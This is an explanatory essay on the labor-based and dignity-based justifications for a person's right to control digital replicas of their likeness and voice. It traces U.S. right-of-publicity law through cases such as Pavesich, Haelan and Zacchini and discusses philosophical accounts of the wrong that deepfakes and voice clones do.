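# Labor-based and dignity-based justifications for controlling a digital replica of one's likeness and voice

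## Digital replicas and the law of a person's likeness

A digital replica is a realistic computer-made copy of an identifiable person's voice or appearance that presents them as doing or saying something they did not. Tom Hanks and Robin Wright agreed to let younger versions of themselves appear in the 2024 film *Here*. A year earlier, an advertisement for a dental plan had used a replica of Hanks without his consent, and he warned fans that he had nothing to do with it.

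In the United States, people whose likeness or voice is copied rely mainly on the right of publicity, a state-law right to stop unauthorized uses of one's name, likeness, voice or other marks of identity. Its roots are more than a century old, but lawyers still disagree about what justifies it. Some give a labor-based justification, that a performer's work made the face or voice valuable. Others give a dignity-based one, that a face is part of a person regardless of its market value, so a bus driver has as good a claim as a film star.

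### Replicas, voice clones and synthetic performers

A voice clone is a digital replica of the voice alone. A common example is the telephone scam in which a criminal uses a copy of a son's or daughter's voice to convince a parent that the child is in trouble and needs money. A synthetic performer is a computer-generated figure that looks like a human performer but is not recognizable as any real person. Examples include computer-generated fashion models and Tilly Norwood, an AI "actress" that appeared in short clips in 2025 and caused an uproar in Hollywood.

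The term "deepfake" overlaps with "digital replica." *Reframing Deepfakes* (Rothman, 2026), a lecture by a law professor who specializes in the right of publicity, defines a deepfake as an image, sound or performance that appears to be an authentic recording of a person but is not. Legal definitions differ on whether the fake must be likely to deceive. The NO FAKES Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2025, requires only a highly realistic representation that people can readily identify as a particular individual. A Pennsylvania criminal statute covers only fakes that are likely to deceive a reasonable person. A clearly labeled replica would therefore meet the bill's definition but probably not the Pennsylvania statute's.

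Making a replica now takes little more than recordings of the person and a consumer tool. Rothman points to OpenAI's video generator Sora 2, which in autumn 2025 could quickly turn existing performances into convincing new ones by real actors or anyone else. In February 2026, a short film of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting drew attention to Seedance 2.0, a model from TikTok's owner. Students have used generative tools to make pornographic fakes of their classmates. Replicas predate these tools. When Crispin Glover did not return for the 1989 sequel to *Back to the Future*, the studio combined old footage of him with another actor in a prosthetic mask.

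### From privacy to publicity

An earlier change in technology produced the first American law on the subject. Rothman's testimony to a House subcommittee, *Statement of Jennifer E. Rothman* (2024), describes how cheap, fast cameras in the late 1800s let amateurs photograph strangers in the street or at the beach, while better printing put the pictures into newspapers and advertisements. In 1890 the actor Marion Manola sued over a photograph taken of her on stage, and won.

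Brandeis and Warren took up Manola's complaint in *The Right to Privacy* (*Harvard Law Review*, December 1890). They argued that the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, already contained the means to protect people from unwanted publicity. They were concerned with people who wanted to be left alone, and much less with earnings.

In 1902, New York's highest court voted four to three to reject Abigail Roberson's claim over the use of her photograph. Roberson, a teenager, had sat for the photograph for her own use and then found her face on 25,000 advertisements for flour. Her complaint said that people who recognized the picture had jeered at her, and that a nervous shock had put her in bed under a doctor's care. According to Gizmodo, Chief Judge Alton Parker reasoned that there was no right of privacy in law, that nobody had stolen any physical property of hers, that her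 reputation was undamaged, and that her distress was purely mental. Judge John Clinton Gray, in dissent, would have given her the same property right against commercial use of her face that she would have had in her own writings.

The decision caused an outcry, and in 1903 the legislature reversed it with a statute that made it a misdemeanor to use a living person's name, portrait or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. The statute, which remains in force, also let the person sue. The legislature added voice to the civil claim in 1995, according to the *New York* page of Rothman's Roadmap to the Right of Publicity. Other states soon followed New York in recognizing similar rights, mostly through their courts, and Georgia's 1905 *Pavesich* decision became the best-known early example.

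Privacy rights were personal, and nobody could sell them. Haelan had contracts that gave it exclusive use of baseball players' photographs to sell chewing gum. Topps, a rival, knew about the contracts and used some of the same players' pictures anyway. It argued that a player who signed with Haelan had merely promised not to sue Haelan for invading his privacy. Because that right was personal, Topps said, Haelan had acquired nothing that a competitor could take.

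In *Haelan Laboratories, Inc. v. Topps Chewing Gum, Inc.*, Judge Frank (1953) noted that existing law already made it wrong for Topps to talk a player into breaking his promise. But some of the contracts had reached Topps through an independent company, and Topps may have used other pictures without consent. To cover these cases, Frank held that, apart from privacy, a person has "a right in the publicity value of his photograph", which he called a "right of publicity". The person can grant this right exclusively to someone else, who can then enforce it. Frank observed that actors and ballplayers were seldom hurt by seeing themselves in advertisements but would be hurt by not being paid, and that an advertiser would usually pay only for a picture its competitors could not use.

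Scholars dispute how much *Haelan* changed. In the standard account, privacy law had failed celebrities and *Haelan* fixed the problem. In a 2018 history of the right, Rothman argues that privacy suits had protected famous people well, and that the companies wanted a stronger legal claim against players who signed with two of them. *Privacy, Property, and Publicity*, Lemley's 2019 review of that book, finds the history largely persuasive but doubts the remedy, a return to early privacy rights. Lemley argues that those rights were already sprawling and already a kind of property, so returning to them would remove the power to sell without narrowing the right much. Both accounts agree that *Haelan* added transferability, which allowed the identity-holder (the person whose face or voice it is) and the owner of the rights to be different parties.

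### What a claimant has to show

Nearly every state now gives living people some claim of this kind, but the conditions differ. Many courts start from a formula in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American injury law, which makes a person liable for appropriating another's name or likeness "to his own use or benefit". Post and Rothman, in *The First Amendment and the Right(s) of Publicity* (2020), trace much of the confusion in the field to that formula, because it describes the defendant's conduct but not the harm the law is meant to prevent.

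The states have filled the gap in different ways. Some require the claimant to have a commercially valuable identity, which in practice often means fame, and some cover only commercial uses. Some focus on economic loss, while others also compensate for hurt feelings, and in many a claimant can win damages and a court order without proving a specific loss. Suppose somebody clones a schoolteacher's voice for a free comic video. The teacher probably has no claim under New York's general statute, because the use is neither advertising nor trade. California's common law covers a use to the defendant's advantage, "commercially or otherwise", so she might have a claim there if she can show an injury.

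### Four rationales and four interests

Four accounts of what is wrong with an unauthorized replica underlie these differences, and the fake dental advertisement can illustrate all four. Under the labor rationale, people deserve control of their likeness or performance, or pay for it, because their work made it valuable. Hanks's decades of acting made his face worth copying.

The dignity rationale rests on being a person, so it applies whether or not someone has a career. It includes an autonomy interest in deciding how one is presented to others, even when the presentation is harmless, and a narrow dignity interest in not being degraded or humiliated. Using a person's replica in a dental advertisement hardly affects the narrow interest, but using it in pornography violates that interest directly.

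Under the reputation rationale, a replica is wrong when it misleads people about what someone said, did or endorsed, or lowers that person's standing. For example, viewers might have thought that Hanks recommended the plan. The market-substitution rationale treats a replica as wrong when it replaces paid work by the person copied.

Post and Rothman arrived at a different set of four by asking which interests claimants bring to court. Their right of performance protects an act that somebody deliberately created, such as a song or a stunt. The performer need not be famous or have earned anything from it. The right extends to new performances built from recordings of old ones. In their example, a studio making a sequel to *Top Gun* could violate the right by digitally reworking Tom Cruise's original performance, but not by hiring another actor to imitate him. They wrote before the current video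 and voice models, and it is less clear how the test applies to a clone that a model has learned from hundreds of recordings without reusing any one of them.

Their right of commercial value protects the market value of an identity, apart from any particular performance. They limit it to three harms rather than treating it as general ownership of one's identity, because biographers and gossip magazines also profit from famous people and nobody thinks they should need permission. Confusion occurs when the public wrongly believes that someone took part in or endorsed something. Diminishment occurs when a use in advertising or selling ordinary goods cheapens an already valuable identity, as the talk-show host Johnny Carson complained when a company sold "Here's Johnny" portable toilets. Unjust enrichment occurs when an advertiser uses an identity without paying when it should have paid. People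 who aren't famous can also bring this last claim, as Facebook users did after their names and pictures appeared in advertisements shown to their friends.

The right of control would let people prohibit uses of their identity without having to prove harm, much as a copyright holder can prohibit copying. Post and Rothman base this right on autonomy and see a resemblance to European data-protection law, but they warn that it could suppress much ordinary information about people. Their right of dignity protects people from uses that a reasonable person would find highly offensive, such as putting a model's picture in an advertisement for a strip club without her consent.

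The two sets of four overlap without lining up.

| Interest in Post and Rothman | Nearest rationale | Where the match is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Labor, market substitution | Protects a particular act, not a face or voice as such. A replica made without captured performances falls outside it, even if it costs the performer a job. |
| Commercial value | Market substitution, reputation, labor | Reputation matters here only in commerce. Unjust enrichment also helps people who never worked to make their identity valuable. |
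| Control | Dignity rationale (autonomy interest) | Courts often call this interest property, which sounds like the labor rationale, yet nobody produces their own features by working. |
| Dignity | Dignity rationale (narrow dignity interest) | A false portrayal may also damage reputation, but a use can degrade someone without deceiving anyone. |

The table has no separate row for reputation because other claims already protect it in part. The main ones are defamation, which covers false statements that lower a person's standing, and false light, which covers highly offensive false portrayals.

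### Refusing a use and charging for it

A person's claim over their likeness can be a veto, which lets them refuse a use, or a payment right, which lets the use go ahead for a price. American copyright law, for example, gives songwriters a payment right. Once a song has been released, anyone may record a cover by paying the songwriter a set royalty, and the songwriter cannot refuse.

Someone who can veto uses of their likeness can also earn money by selling permission, but a right to earn money from a likeness does not by itself include a veto. The ballplayers in *Haelan* could charge for exclusivity only because the law would keep other gum companies from using their pictures.

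New York's law provides both forms of protection. According to the New York State Senate's *Action for injunction and for damages* page, a person whose likeness or voice is used for advertising or trade without written consent may sue "to prevent and restrain the use" and recover damages for injuries already suffered. The right to prevent the use is the veto, which a court enforces by an injunction, an order to stop. If a court awarded only damages, and set them at the ordinary licensing fee, the result would be close to a payment right, because an advertiser could use the likeness first and pay that fee if caught.

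The appropriate form of remedy depends on the rationale. If the dental advertisement wronged Hanks by not paying him, his usual fee would largely make up for it. If the wrong was that someone else decided what he would appear to say, paying him afterward would not undo it, and he might have refused the job at any price.

The rationale also determines who can complain and about what. Roberson had done no work to make her face valuable and had lost no jobs, so arguments from labor and market substitution would have done little to support her claim, while an argument from dignity fits her case. A prominent label reading "AI-generated" answers much of the reputation objection, since viewers then know that the person never spoke the words. The label does not help someone who did not want to appear at all, and as Rothman told Congress, a disclaimer does not defeat a right-of-publicity claim either.

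The same question arises over how long protection should last. People can't feel humiliated after they die, though while alive they may care about what others will later do with their image. Earnings can pass to heirs, as copyrights do, and Post and Rothman accept that a limited period of protection after death may make sense for performances. Heirs who inherit such a right can refuse a use or charge for it. It is harder to justify letting them also make the dead person speak on the basis of an interest in being paid.

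## The case from labor and desert

Most people accept that farmers and carpenters own their labor and therefore deserve the value it creates. The labor rationale applies the same reasoning to performers, whose work creates the value of a performance and, over a career, may also create the value of a name or a face. Someone who copies the performance and sells the copy benefits without doing the work. Lawyers call such a gain unjust enrichment when fairness requires the recipient to give it back.

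### From Locke's acorns to Nimmer's celebrities

The classic labor argument comes from the English philosopher John Locke, in the chapter *Of Property* in *Two Treatises of Government Book II* (1689). Locke asked how anyone could come to own part of a world that God had given to everybody. He started from the premise that "every man has a property in his own person", and so in the work of his own hands. Someone who gathers acorns under an oak mixes his labor with them, and nobody else may then take them. But he must leave "enough, and as good" for others and may not take more than he can use before it spoils. Locke also estimated that labor accounts for at least nine-tenths of the value of the earth's useful products, and in most cases for ninety-nine hundredths. Anyone who takes land that another person has already improved, when equally good land lies free, wants "the benefit of another's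 pains" and has no right to it.

Melville Nimmer, a lawyer at Paramount Pictures, applied this reasoning to fame a year after *Haelan*. In *The Right of Publicity* (1954), he complained that privacy law compensated celebrities for injured feelings, and he wanted courts to measure damages by the market value of what the advertiser took. In one case, the organizers of a six-day bicycle race had printed the name and photograph of a performer called Bronco Charlie in their program without his permission. He admitted that this had not humiliated him, and the court awarded him six cents. A dancer whose picture had appeared in shoe advertisements won $300, but only for injured feelings. Nimmer appealed to an "axiom" that every person is "entitled to the fruit of his labors" unless important public policies weigh against it. He observed that people usually acquire valuable publicity only after spending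 considerable time, effort, skill and even money.

Some of Nimmer's conclusions would seem odd under any rationale other than labor. People can sell what they have made, so he treated publicity as property that a buyer could own and enforce. He would also have given a right to the owner of Lassie, the film dog, because an animal's fame can be worth money too. He extended the right to everyone because he thought it impractical to separate celebrities from other people, though an unknown plaintiff would usually recover much less than a film star.

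### The human cannonball

In Hugo Zacchini's act, which lasted about fifteen seconds, a cannon shot him into a net some 200 feet away. According to his complaint, his father had invented the act and only his family had performed it for the past fifty years. In August 1972 he was performing at the Geauga County Fair in Burton, Ohio, in a fenced area surrounded by grandstands. Fairgoers paid no separate charge to watch. A freelance reporter for a Scripps-Howard television station brought a small movie camera, and Zacchini asked him not to film. The reporter complied, but he returned the next day on the instructions of the station's news producer and filmed the whole act. The station showed the film on the eleven o'clock news, with a friendly script that urged viewers to see the act in person.

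Zacchini sued, alleging that the broadcast had cost him $25,000. The trial court ruled for the station, but an appeals court reversed. Ohio's highest court agreed that Zacchini had a right to the publicity value of his performance. But it held that the First Amendment protected a news report on a matter of public interest unless the station meant to injure him or to exploit the act for some private purpose.

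The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four in *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting Co.* (1977). Justice White, writing for the majority, held that the Constitution does not protect news media when they broadcast "a performer's entire act without his consent". Ohio could make the station pay, just as it could for broadcasting a copyrighted play. It could also choose to excuse the press under its own law.

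The station had relied on cases about false and distressing publicity, which protect reputation. White distinguished these from the right of publicity, which he wrote is about "the right of the individual to reap the reward of his endeavors" and has "little to do with protecting feelings or reputation". He described the act as the product of Zacchini's talents and energy, and of much time, effort and expense. People who could watch it free on television would be less willing to pay to see it at a fair. White thought this might be the strongest possible case for a right of publicity, because the station had taken the activity that earned Zacchini his reputation, while an advertiser who uses a star's name takes only the reputation.

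The opinion also relies on public benefit, apart from what Zacchini deserved. White added that Ohio's rule gave performers an economic incentive to invest in acts that the public would enjoy. He also noted that if the broadcast had drawn bigger crowds to the fair, Zacchini could not have proved damages and would have recovered nothing. On a strict view of desert, the station would owe him something for using his work even if the broadcast had helped him. Justice Powell pointed out in dissent that the majority inconsistently spoke of unjust enrichment while measuring the performer's loss, and that the station had earned no more than its normal advertising revenue that evening.

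Powell also doubted that anyone could say what an "entire act" was. The firing had probably followed several minutes of fanfare, with an introduction and a last check of the cannon. If so, the fifteen-second clip left out most of the act. He feared that editors who were unsure what counted as an entire act would drop the footage.

Justice White stressed that Zacchini had not tried to stop the broadcast and "simply wants to be paid for it". That is true of the lawsuit, though Zacchini had first asked the reporter not to film. The labor rationale can support a right to keep others out if work creates property, as Locke thought, or only a right to payment if work creates just a claim to a fair reward.

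### Faces, voices and performances

If labor justifies control of a likeness, the designers of Lil Miquela, a computer-generated influencer with millions of Instagram followers, have a better claim to her face than most people have to their own. Schwartz (2025) draws this awkward conclusion in *AI Influencers and a Right of Publicity*. Most people get their names from their parents and their looks, at least initially, from their genes, while Lil Miquela's designers put a great deal of work into creating her name, face and personality.

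Locke holds that people own their persons before they do any work, and he relies on this premise to explain why their labor belongs to them. If owning one's person includes owning one's face, and that is enough to justify control over it, then labor adds nothing and the argument is about personhood.

A better reply concedes that labor does not justify a claim to one's face, but holds that it justifies a claim to one's performance. On Post and Rothman's reading, *Zacchini* was a dispute over who could distribute "a discrete set of acts in space and time", which differ from Zacchini's likeness even though he used his body to perform them. Moldawer's *From Now to Eternity* (2025) quotes a similar remark from a Yale workshop, that Zacchini's claim would have been the same if he had launched a pig. His family would still have developed the act, and the station would still have shown all of it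 without paying.

Limiting the claim to performances also makes the incentive argument more plausible. Post and Rothman accept that society has a reason to encourage performances, which add to the culture, but they see no reason to encourage fame for its own sake. In *Private Ownership of Public Image* (1993), Madow had already doubted that the right of publicity makes anyone work much harder. Copyright protects a novelist's main income, whereas the right to license one's face for T-shirts protects side income. Madow thought that a quarterback with a multimillion-dollar salary was unlikely to quit because strangers could sell posters of him.

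A voice is partly natural, like a face, and partly the product of work, like a performance. Its natural pitch and grain come from anatomy, but a soprano's control or a cartoon character's squeak takes practice. The labor rationale easily covers a recording of the soprano's aria, but it is harder to say whether it covers the sound of her voice apart from anything she has sung. The Supreme Court noted in a footnote that Zacchini was not claiming a right to prevent the station from staging its own human cannonball act, so the Court did not have to decide how far such a right would reach. If labor grounds a claim only to the performance itself, the soprano's years of training give her a claim to what she has sung but not against a rival who learned to sound like her.

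This argument does little for people who have never sold their image. Nimmer would let them sue, but their damages would depend largely on fame, so most would receive only a nominal sum. The performance version protects unknown performers better, since a wedding singer's recording took work whether or not the singer is famous. But it doesn't help a student whose classmates have put her face into a pornographic fake, because her face is not a performance and she has no earnings to lose.

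### Who makes a star

Madow's article contains the most detailed criticism of Nimmer's claim that celebrities create their own publicity value. Courts and scholars had compared the celebrity to a carpenter who turns a cheap piece of wood into a chair. Madow replied that other people confer fame, so nobody can make themselves famous the way they can make a chair.

His main example, based on work by the historian Marshall Missner, is Albert Einstein. Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg made discoveries of similar importance, yet advertisers put only Einstein's face on T-shirts. When Einstein reached New York in April 1921 with a Zionist delegation, Jewish New Yorkers turned out in large numbers, particularly for its leader, Chaim Weizmann, but newspapers reported the crowd as a hero's welcome for Einstein. Reporters then sought him out and found a modest man in rumpled clothes who gave them amusing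 quotations. Einstein went along with this, but the press and the public were mostly responsible for making him a symbol of genius.

Other people also help create the value of an entertainer's image. MGM presented Judy Garland as the girl next door. After the studio fired her and she attempted suicide, many gay men in American cities saw their own situation in her fragile show of normality. This created a new market, and in 1982 a card company sold a greeting card that showed Garland as Dorothy in a gay bar. Madow asks why Garland or MGM should own the value of that card when her fans had given the image the meaning that made it sell. He also discusses Robert Young, whose appeal in Sanka coffee advertisements came from the wise father and the kindly doctor he had played on television. Screenwriters had created both characters.

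Celebrities work on their images. The actor Tony Roberts told New York legislators that an actor spends a lifetime choosing roles, endorsements and causes, and pays managers and press agents to help. Madow does not deny this, but he argues that effort is only one ingredient in the image, and that performers deserve the value they add to what they started with, which may be far less than the market price of the result.

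That criticism reduces the performer's share without giving any of it to the copier, who did none of the work. Madow anticipated this reply and answered that American law usually lets people profit from other people's efforts. People who copied the idea of the supermarket or the drive-in bank did not have to pay its inventor. The creator of a copied style or method can also keep using it, though with less profit. Madow quotes a judgment by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, who refused to stop a television station from filming the Boston Marathon although a rival had bought the broadcast rights. Breyer wrote that someone who clears a swamp or teaches school creates value beyond what they are paid, and that the law lets others receive it free.

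Unjust enrichment therefore needs support from some other argument. In *Zacchini* the Supreme Court quoted the legal scholar Harry Kalven, who saw no social purpose in letting a defendant take for free something "for which he would normally pay". But an advertiser would normally pay only if law or custom already required it. Lemley calls the reasoning close to a tautology, since it treats the enrichment as unjust just because it is enrichment. In 1996 a federal appeals court described a version of the argument in which it does not matter whether a celebrity's value came from hard work, the media or "pure dumb luck". That version avoids Madow's objection, but it no longer explains why the value belongs to the celebrity.

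Labor can explain the claim to control when the copier has taken a performance. Zacchini's family created his act, even if the news made him famous. Madow allowed that liability might be right when copying threatens to destroy someone's livelihood, and Zacchini's case meets that condition. In 1993 Madow saw no such threat from T-shirts, because performers would still be hired for films and concerts however many were sold. A replica that can act or narrate competes with performers for work, which brings in the market-substitution rationale.

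The people who build replicas work too. Some of the unauthorized sellers Madow discusses added something of their own. One company, for example, printed "Off With Her Head" under a photograph of the hotel owner Leona Helmsley during her tax trial. Building a convincing replica takes far more skill than that. Locke would reply that working on what someone else has already improved gives no right to take it from them. But his examples are things like acorns and fields, which one person's use denies to another, while any number of people can use a recording at once. It seems more reasonable for builders to keep the value their engineering adds and pay for what came from the performer.

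### Recordings as training data

Suppose a company trains a voice model on an audiobook narrator's recordings and then sells a clone of the narrator's voice. The finished product need not contain a copy of any one recording. Under the labor rationale, the question is whether the company owes the narrator something for the hours of work spent recording.

The argument for payment starts from *Zacchini*. Reading a book aloud well is a performance, and a company that wanted such recordings made to order would have to hire a narrator. Post and Rothman's right of performance already extends to new performances built from recordings of old ones. A supporter of payment can argue that training is another way of building them, since the clone pauses where it does because the narrator worked out where to pause. On this view, the company has taken the activity by which the narrator earns a living, and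 it could have paid for the recordings as it pays for its engineers and computers.

A developer can answer that the model learned how the narrator reads and did not take any particular reading. Zacchini claimed no right to stop other people from staging a cannonball act, and a young narrator may study an older one's recordings without owing her anything. Madow's examples of lawful imitation fit this answer well, although he wrote long before voice models. Schwartz also helps the developer by crediting the people who design an artificial persona with the labor that makes it valuable. On this view, the narrator's earlier work is raw material like that used by every new performer.

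The comparison with a human student is weaker than it looks because a student still has to do the work of reading each new book and usually ends up sounding like somebody else. A clone reads new books with no further work from any professional narrator, and the company sells it because it sounds like the narrator it copies. For a clone of one identifiable professional, the case for payment seems stronger than the comparison with a student.

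Each speaker's claim gets smaller as the number of speakers grows. A general voice model may draw on many thousands of people, and no one speaker accounts for much of its value. Locke noted a similar problem with a loaf of bread, which depends on the plowman and the baker but also on whoever trained the oxen, mined the iron and felled the timber for the plow. He thought it almost impossible to list them all. A developer could say the same about a training set, but a long list of contributors doesn't remove the need to pay for their work, and somebody normally pays the miner and the woodcutter along the way. If the developer copied the recordings from the internet, the speakers may never have been paid. Their labor then supports a modest fee for each of them, perhaps close to the ordinary price of recording the same amount of speech.

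Many speakers have already been paid for their work. Locke assumed that "the turfs my servant has cut" belonged to the master, and an employer can make the same claim to a performance it commissioned. In a case that Post and Rothman cite, a worker at the video game company Activision Blizzard sued after it reused her voice performance in a game without further pay or permission. A federal court dismissed the claim in 2012, ruling that copyright law overrode it, and an appeals court agreed in 2015. Zacchini was in a stronger position because the station had filmed him without his permission.

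The narrator can reply that a fee for reading one book was never meant to cover a machine that can read every later book. This is a good argument about what the parties agreed to, but to show that they deserve more, narrators must also explain why they should share in the extra value when Breyer's schoolteacher does not. The most likely explanation is that the clone takes the narrator's future jobs, whereas pupils seldom take their teacher's job.

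The labor claim is weakest when a tool needs only a few seconds of speech. A criminal who clones a woman's voice from her voicemail greeting has used almost none of her work, so on this rationale he owes her almost nothing. As cloning tools need less audio, more of the people they copy will have a labor claim as weak as hers.

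## The case from dignity and autonomy

A criminal who clones a woman's voice from her voicemail greeting makes her appear to say things she never chose to say. Under the dignity rationale, this is enough to give her grounds for complaint, however little of her work he took.

### Two complaints under one name

The autonomy interest and the narrow dignity interest are easy to confuse, because a pornographic replica, the most familiar example, harms both.

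Suppose instead that a blood-donation charity makes a video with a digital replica of a retired nurse. The replica warmly urges people to give blood, which the nurse thinks they should do. A caption says that the figure is computer-generated and that the nurse took no part. She has never charged for an appearance and never would. The video doesn't degrade her, mislead anyone or take any work away from her. If she still has a complaint, it is that the charity made a decision that was hers to make, which was whether to appear.

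A person's reasons for objecting to a replica need not be admirable. In *Whose Who?*, Haemmerli (1999) imagined a fake that shows a secretly homophobic actor hosting a telethon for gay men's health. The autonomy interest protects the actor's choice whatever his reasons, even though the cause is good and his objection is ugly.

A replica can also harm a person's dignity without violating their autonomy. A comedian might license a replica that humiliates him on screen. He chose it, so his autonomy is intact, and only someone who thinks dignity limits what people may consent to would object.

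### The man who did

The first clear judicial statement of the autonomy interest is the Supreme Court of Georgia's *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Co.* (1905). According to his petition, the artist Paolo Pavesich found his photograph in an advertisement in the *Atlanta Constitution*, next to one of a sickly, badly dressed man. The caption over Pavesich read "Do it now. The man who did," and the other man was labeled "The man who didn't." Under Pavesich's picture was a statement, written as if by him, that he had bought life insurance in his healthy years, that his family was now protected and that he was drawing an annual dividend.

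Pavesich had never held a policy with the company. Its agent had obtained the negative from a photographer who knew what it was for. Pavesich sued all three for $25,000, and the trial court dismissed the case.

Justice Cobb, writing for a unanimous court, reinstated the claim. Three years earlier, New York's judges had rejected Abigail Roberson's similar claim, partly because they could find no precedent. Cobb agreed that no court before 1890 had recognized a right of privacy by name, but he thought the principle was much older. Roman law had punished people who merely drew a crowd around someone, and the common law had punished eavesdroppers.

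Cobb argued mainly from liberty, which he took to include choosing how to live as well as freedom from imprisonment. Some people want a public life, some want seclusion, and others want publicity in some matters and privacy in the rest. He concluded that nobody may force a person to go on public display, except for duties such as serving on a jury or testifying. He applied the same rule to a person's picture, so the company had no more authority to display Pavesich's features in its advertising than to put Pavesich himself on exhibition.

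Pavesich therefore did not have to prove financial loss, and he could seek damages for wounded feelings if the law allowed them for similar wrongs. Cobb acknowledged that the line between one person's privacy and another's freedom would sometimes be hard to draw, but he wrote that judges and juries draw such lines for other rights, and that hard cases are no reason to refuse an easy one. He had no doubt that this case was easy, because an advertisement of this kind did not express an opinion that freedom of speech protects.

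The opinion also allows a person to waive the right for one purpose, or in favor of one person, and keep it against everyone else. Candidates for office accept scrutiny of anything that bears on their fitness, but not of their whole lives, and an artist who exhibits paintings has not agreed to appear in insurance advertisements. By the same reasoning, someone who posts holiday photographs online lets people look at them but does not necessarily consent to a replica.

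Pavesich also sued for libel, and Cobb treated that claim separately from the privacy claim. The words in the advertisement were harmless, even flattering, since they made Pavesich look prudent. But friends who knew he had no policy would conclude that he had lied, either for money or for nothing. Only the libel claim depended on that falsehood, so on Cobb's reasoning Pavesich could have sued for the use of his picture even if he had been a satisfied policyholder.

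Cobb was less careful about the difference between autonomy and degradation. He argued that if an advertiser may print a man's picture in a newspaper, the picture may also hang in a saloon or a brothel. But appearing in a brothel advertisement is humiliating in a way that appearing in an insurance advertisement is not, and some of the argument's force comes from that humiliation. He also compared a person in Pavesich's position to "a slave without hope of freedom", a gross exaggeration in Georgia in 1905, when many people who had been enslaved were still alive. His more modest underlying point is that while the advertisement runs, somebody else is using the man for purposes he did not choose.

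In a 2013 decision that Post and Rothman cite, the same Georgia court recognized that the state's right of publicity protects against injuries to dignity as well as financial losses.

### Freedom, self-definition and property

*Haelan* and the labor arguments that followed it moved the discussion toward money. Haemmerli begins her article with a professor who thinks in those terms. The professor imagines that a car company discovers Eddie Murphy drives one of its models and runs truthful advertisements showing him at the wheel. In the professor's view, Murphy's only real complaint is that he wants to charge for it.

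Haemmerli answers that Murphy might be planning to change brands, might dislike the advertisements or might simply not want to be in them. Whatever his reason, she argues, the choice should be his because he is human, not because of his career. She draws on Immanuel Kant, who held in *The Metaphysics of Morals* that everyone has one innate right simply by being human. This is the right to be free from constraint by another person's choice, as far as that freedom is compatible with everyone else's. Haemmerli treats the right to one's image as innate too, so it does not depend on labor or creation.

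Haemmerli's argument avoids Madow's criticism that the press and the public do much to make someone famous. Critics like Madow conclude that society should be free to use an identity it helped to construct. If Murphy's claim never depended on having made his own fame, showing that others made it does not defeat the claim. Haemmerli also wanted to end the division between publicity law, which covers lost money, and privacy law, which covers hurt feelings, since the same person may have both complaints. She expected a right based on personal freedom to count for more against freedom of speech than a claim to royalties would, but she accepted that Murphy's objection would not always stop the advertisement.

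Haemmerli calls the right to control one's image a property right, but Kant wrote that people are their own masters and not their own property, so they may not dispose of themselves as they please. A Kantian therefore has to treat an image as separate enough from the person to license, yet close enough that using it without permission interferes with that person's freedom. Neither claim is absurd, but they are in tension.

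Mark McKenna, a law professor, made a narrower argument in *The Right of Publicity and Autonomous Self-Definition* (2005). People define themselves to others partly through what they associate with, including the products they endorse and the causes they support. When an advertiser attaches someone's identity to a product, it changes what that identity means to other people, and that person, not the advertiser, has to live with the result. McKenna thought this gave everybody, famous or not, an interest in controlling uses that affect how they define themselves in public. The argument is useful partly because it gives no reason to stop uses that leave a person's public identity unchanged.

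A third line of thought comes from G. W. F. Hegel, who argued that people need to put their will into external things, and have others recognize those things as theirs, in order to be fully persons. In *Property and Personhood* (1982), Margaret Jane Radin turned this into a test that lawyers could use. Insurance money makes up for a wedding ring stolen from a jeweler, but not for one stolen from the person who wears it, because that ring has become part of how she understands her life. Justin Hughes extended personality arguments to intellectual property, including a person's public image, in *The Philosophy of Intellectual Property* (1988).

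A face is more closely bound to a person than a ring is, so Radin's test gives a reason to prefer a veto to a right to payment. But a celebrity who licenses her face to advertise products seems to treat it much as the jeweler treats his stock. On this theory, a schoolteacher who has never sold her image may have a better claim to a veto than a film star does, whereas Nimmer's argument favored the film star.

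### The wrong in making a replica

These theories developed in response to photographs and advertisements. A photograph of Murphy in his car records something he did, whereas a replica can show him doing anything. Philosophers have asked whether using a replica is therefore a different kind of wrong.

De Ruiter (2021) argues in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* that deepfakes are morally suspect but not wrong in themselves. Whether one is wrong depends on whether the person shown would object to the portrayal, whether it deceives viewers, and what its maker intended. For de Ruiter, the distinctive wrong is using a person's digital image or voice to portray them in a way they would be unwilling to accept. On this view, face and voice are so closely tied to identity that protection against such manipulation should be a basic moral right. The nurse in the blood-donation video would have a complaint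 if she objected to how the charity showed her, even though the video deceived nobody and the charity meant well.

A replica can also force its subject to make statements they would rather not make, in order to deny or correct it. Rini and Cohen (2022) call this "illocutionary wronging" in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*. Tom Hanks, for example, had to tell his fans that he had nothing to do with the dental advertisement. He lost control over both what he appeared to say and whether to speak about dental plans at all.

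Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, goes further and argues that making a replica can wrong someone even if nobody else ever sees it. In a case he takes from the philosopher Carl Öhman, a man uses a woman's public photographs to make a pornographic fake of her, and the technology guarantees that she will never find out and that nobody else can ever see it. She suffers no distress and no damage to her reputation or career. Öhman attributed the wrong to pornography's role in the oppression of women. Kirkpatrick accepts that this explains why many real cases are so serious, but he expects most people to think that a rich, straight, white man would be wronged by the same act. Accounts based on how someone appears to others can't explain the wrong either, since nobody else can see the fake.

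Kirkpatrick's own explanation uses a forged check. Suppose A owes B £50 and intends to pay, but before he can, B steals A's checkbook, forges his signature and cashes a check for £50. B has taken only what he was owed, but he has still wronged A, because it was for A to authorize the payment. He thinks people have the same kind of authority over their faces and voices, and that a replica is a forged performance, much like B's forged signature. The authority matters for its own sake, even to people who care little about their public image.

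The check also helps with another of Kirkpatrick's cases. A filmmaker hires a body double to re-enact, frame by frame, a scene that a pornographic actor performed, then puts the actor's face on the double. The result shows nothing false about the actor's career and reveals nothing new to the public. Kirkpatrick holds that the actor still has a complaint, because consenting to one performance is not consenting to a new one.

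He admits that some readers will see the private fake as little more than a sexual fantasy made with better technology, and that argument may not persuade them. The forged check is the more persuasive example because almost everyone agrees that forgery is wrong. It also fits Pavesich's case, where the company wrote a testimonial and used his picture as if it were his signature.

Replicas that can hold a conversation raise another problem. *"Hollow Pursuits" and the Right Not to Be Simulated* separates control over how one is represented from control over the relationships that the representation makes possible. A chatbot with the nurse's face and voice might represent her accurately and still let strangers confide in her, flirt with her or argue with her, without giving her any say in whom she deals with.

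### Shame and the loss of face

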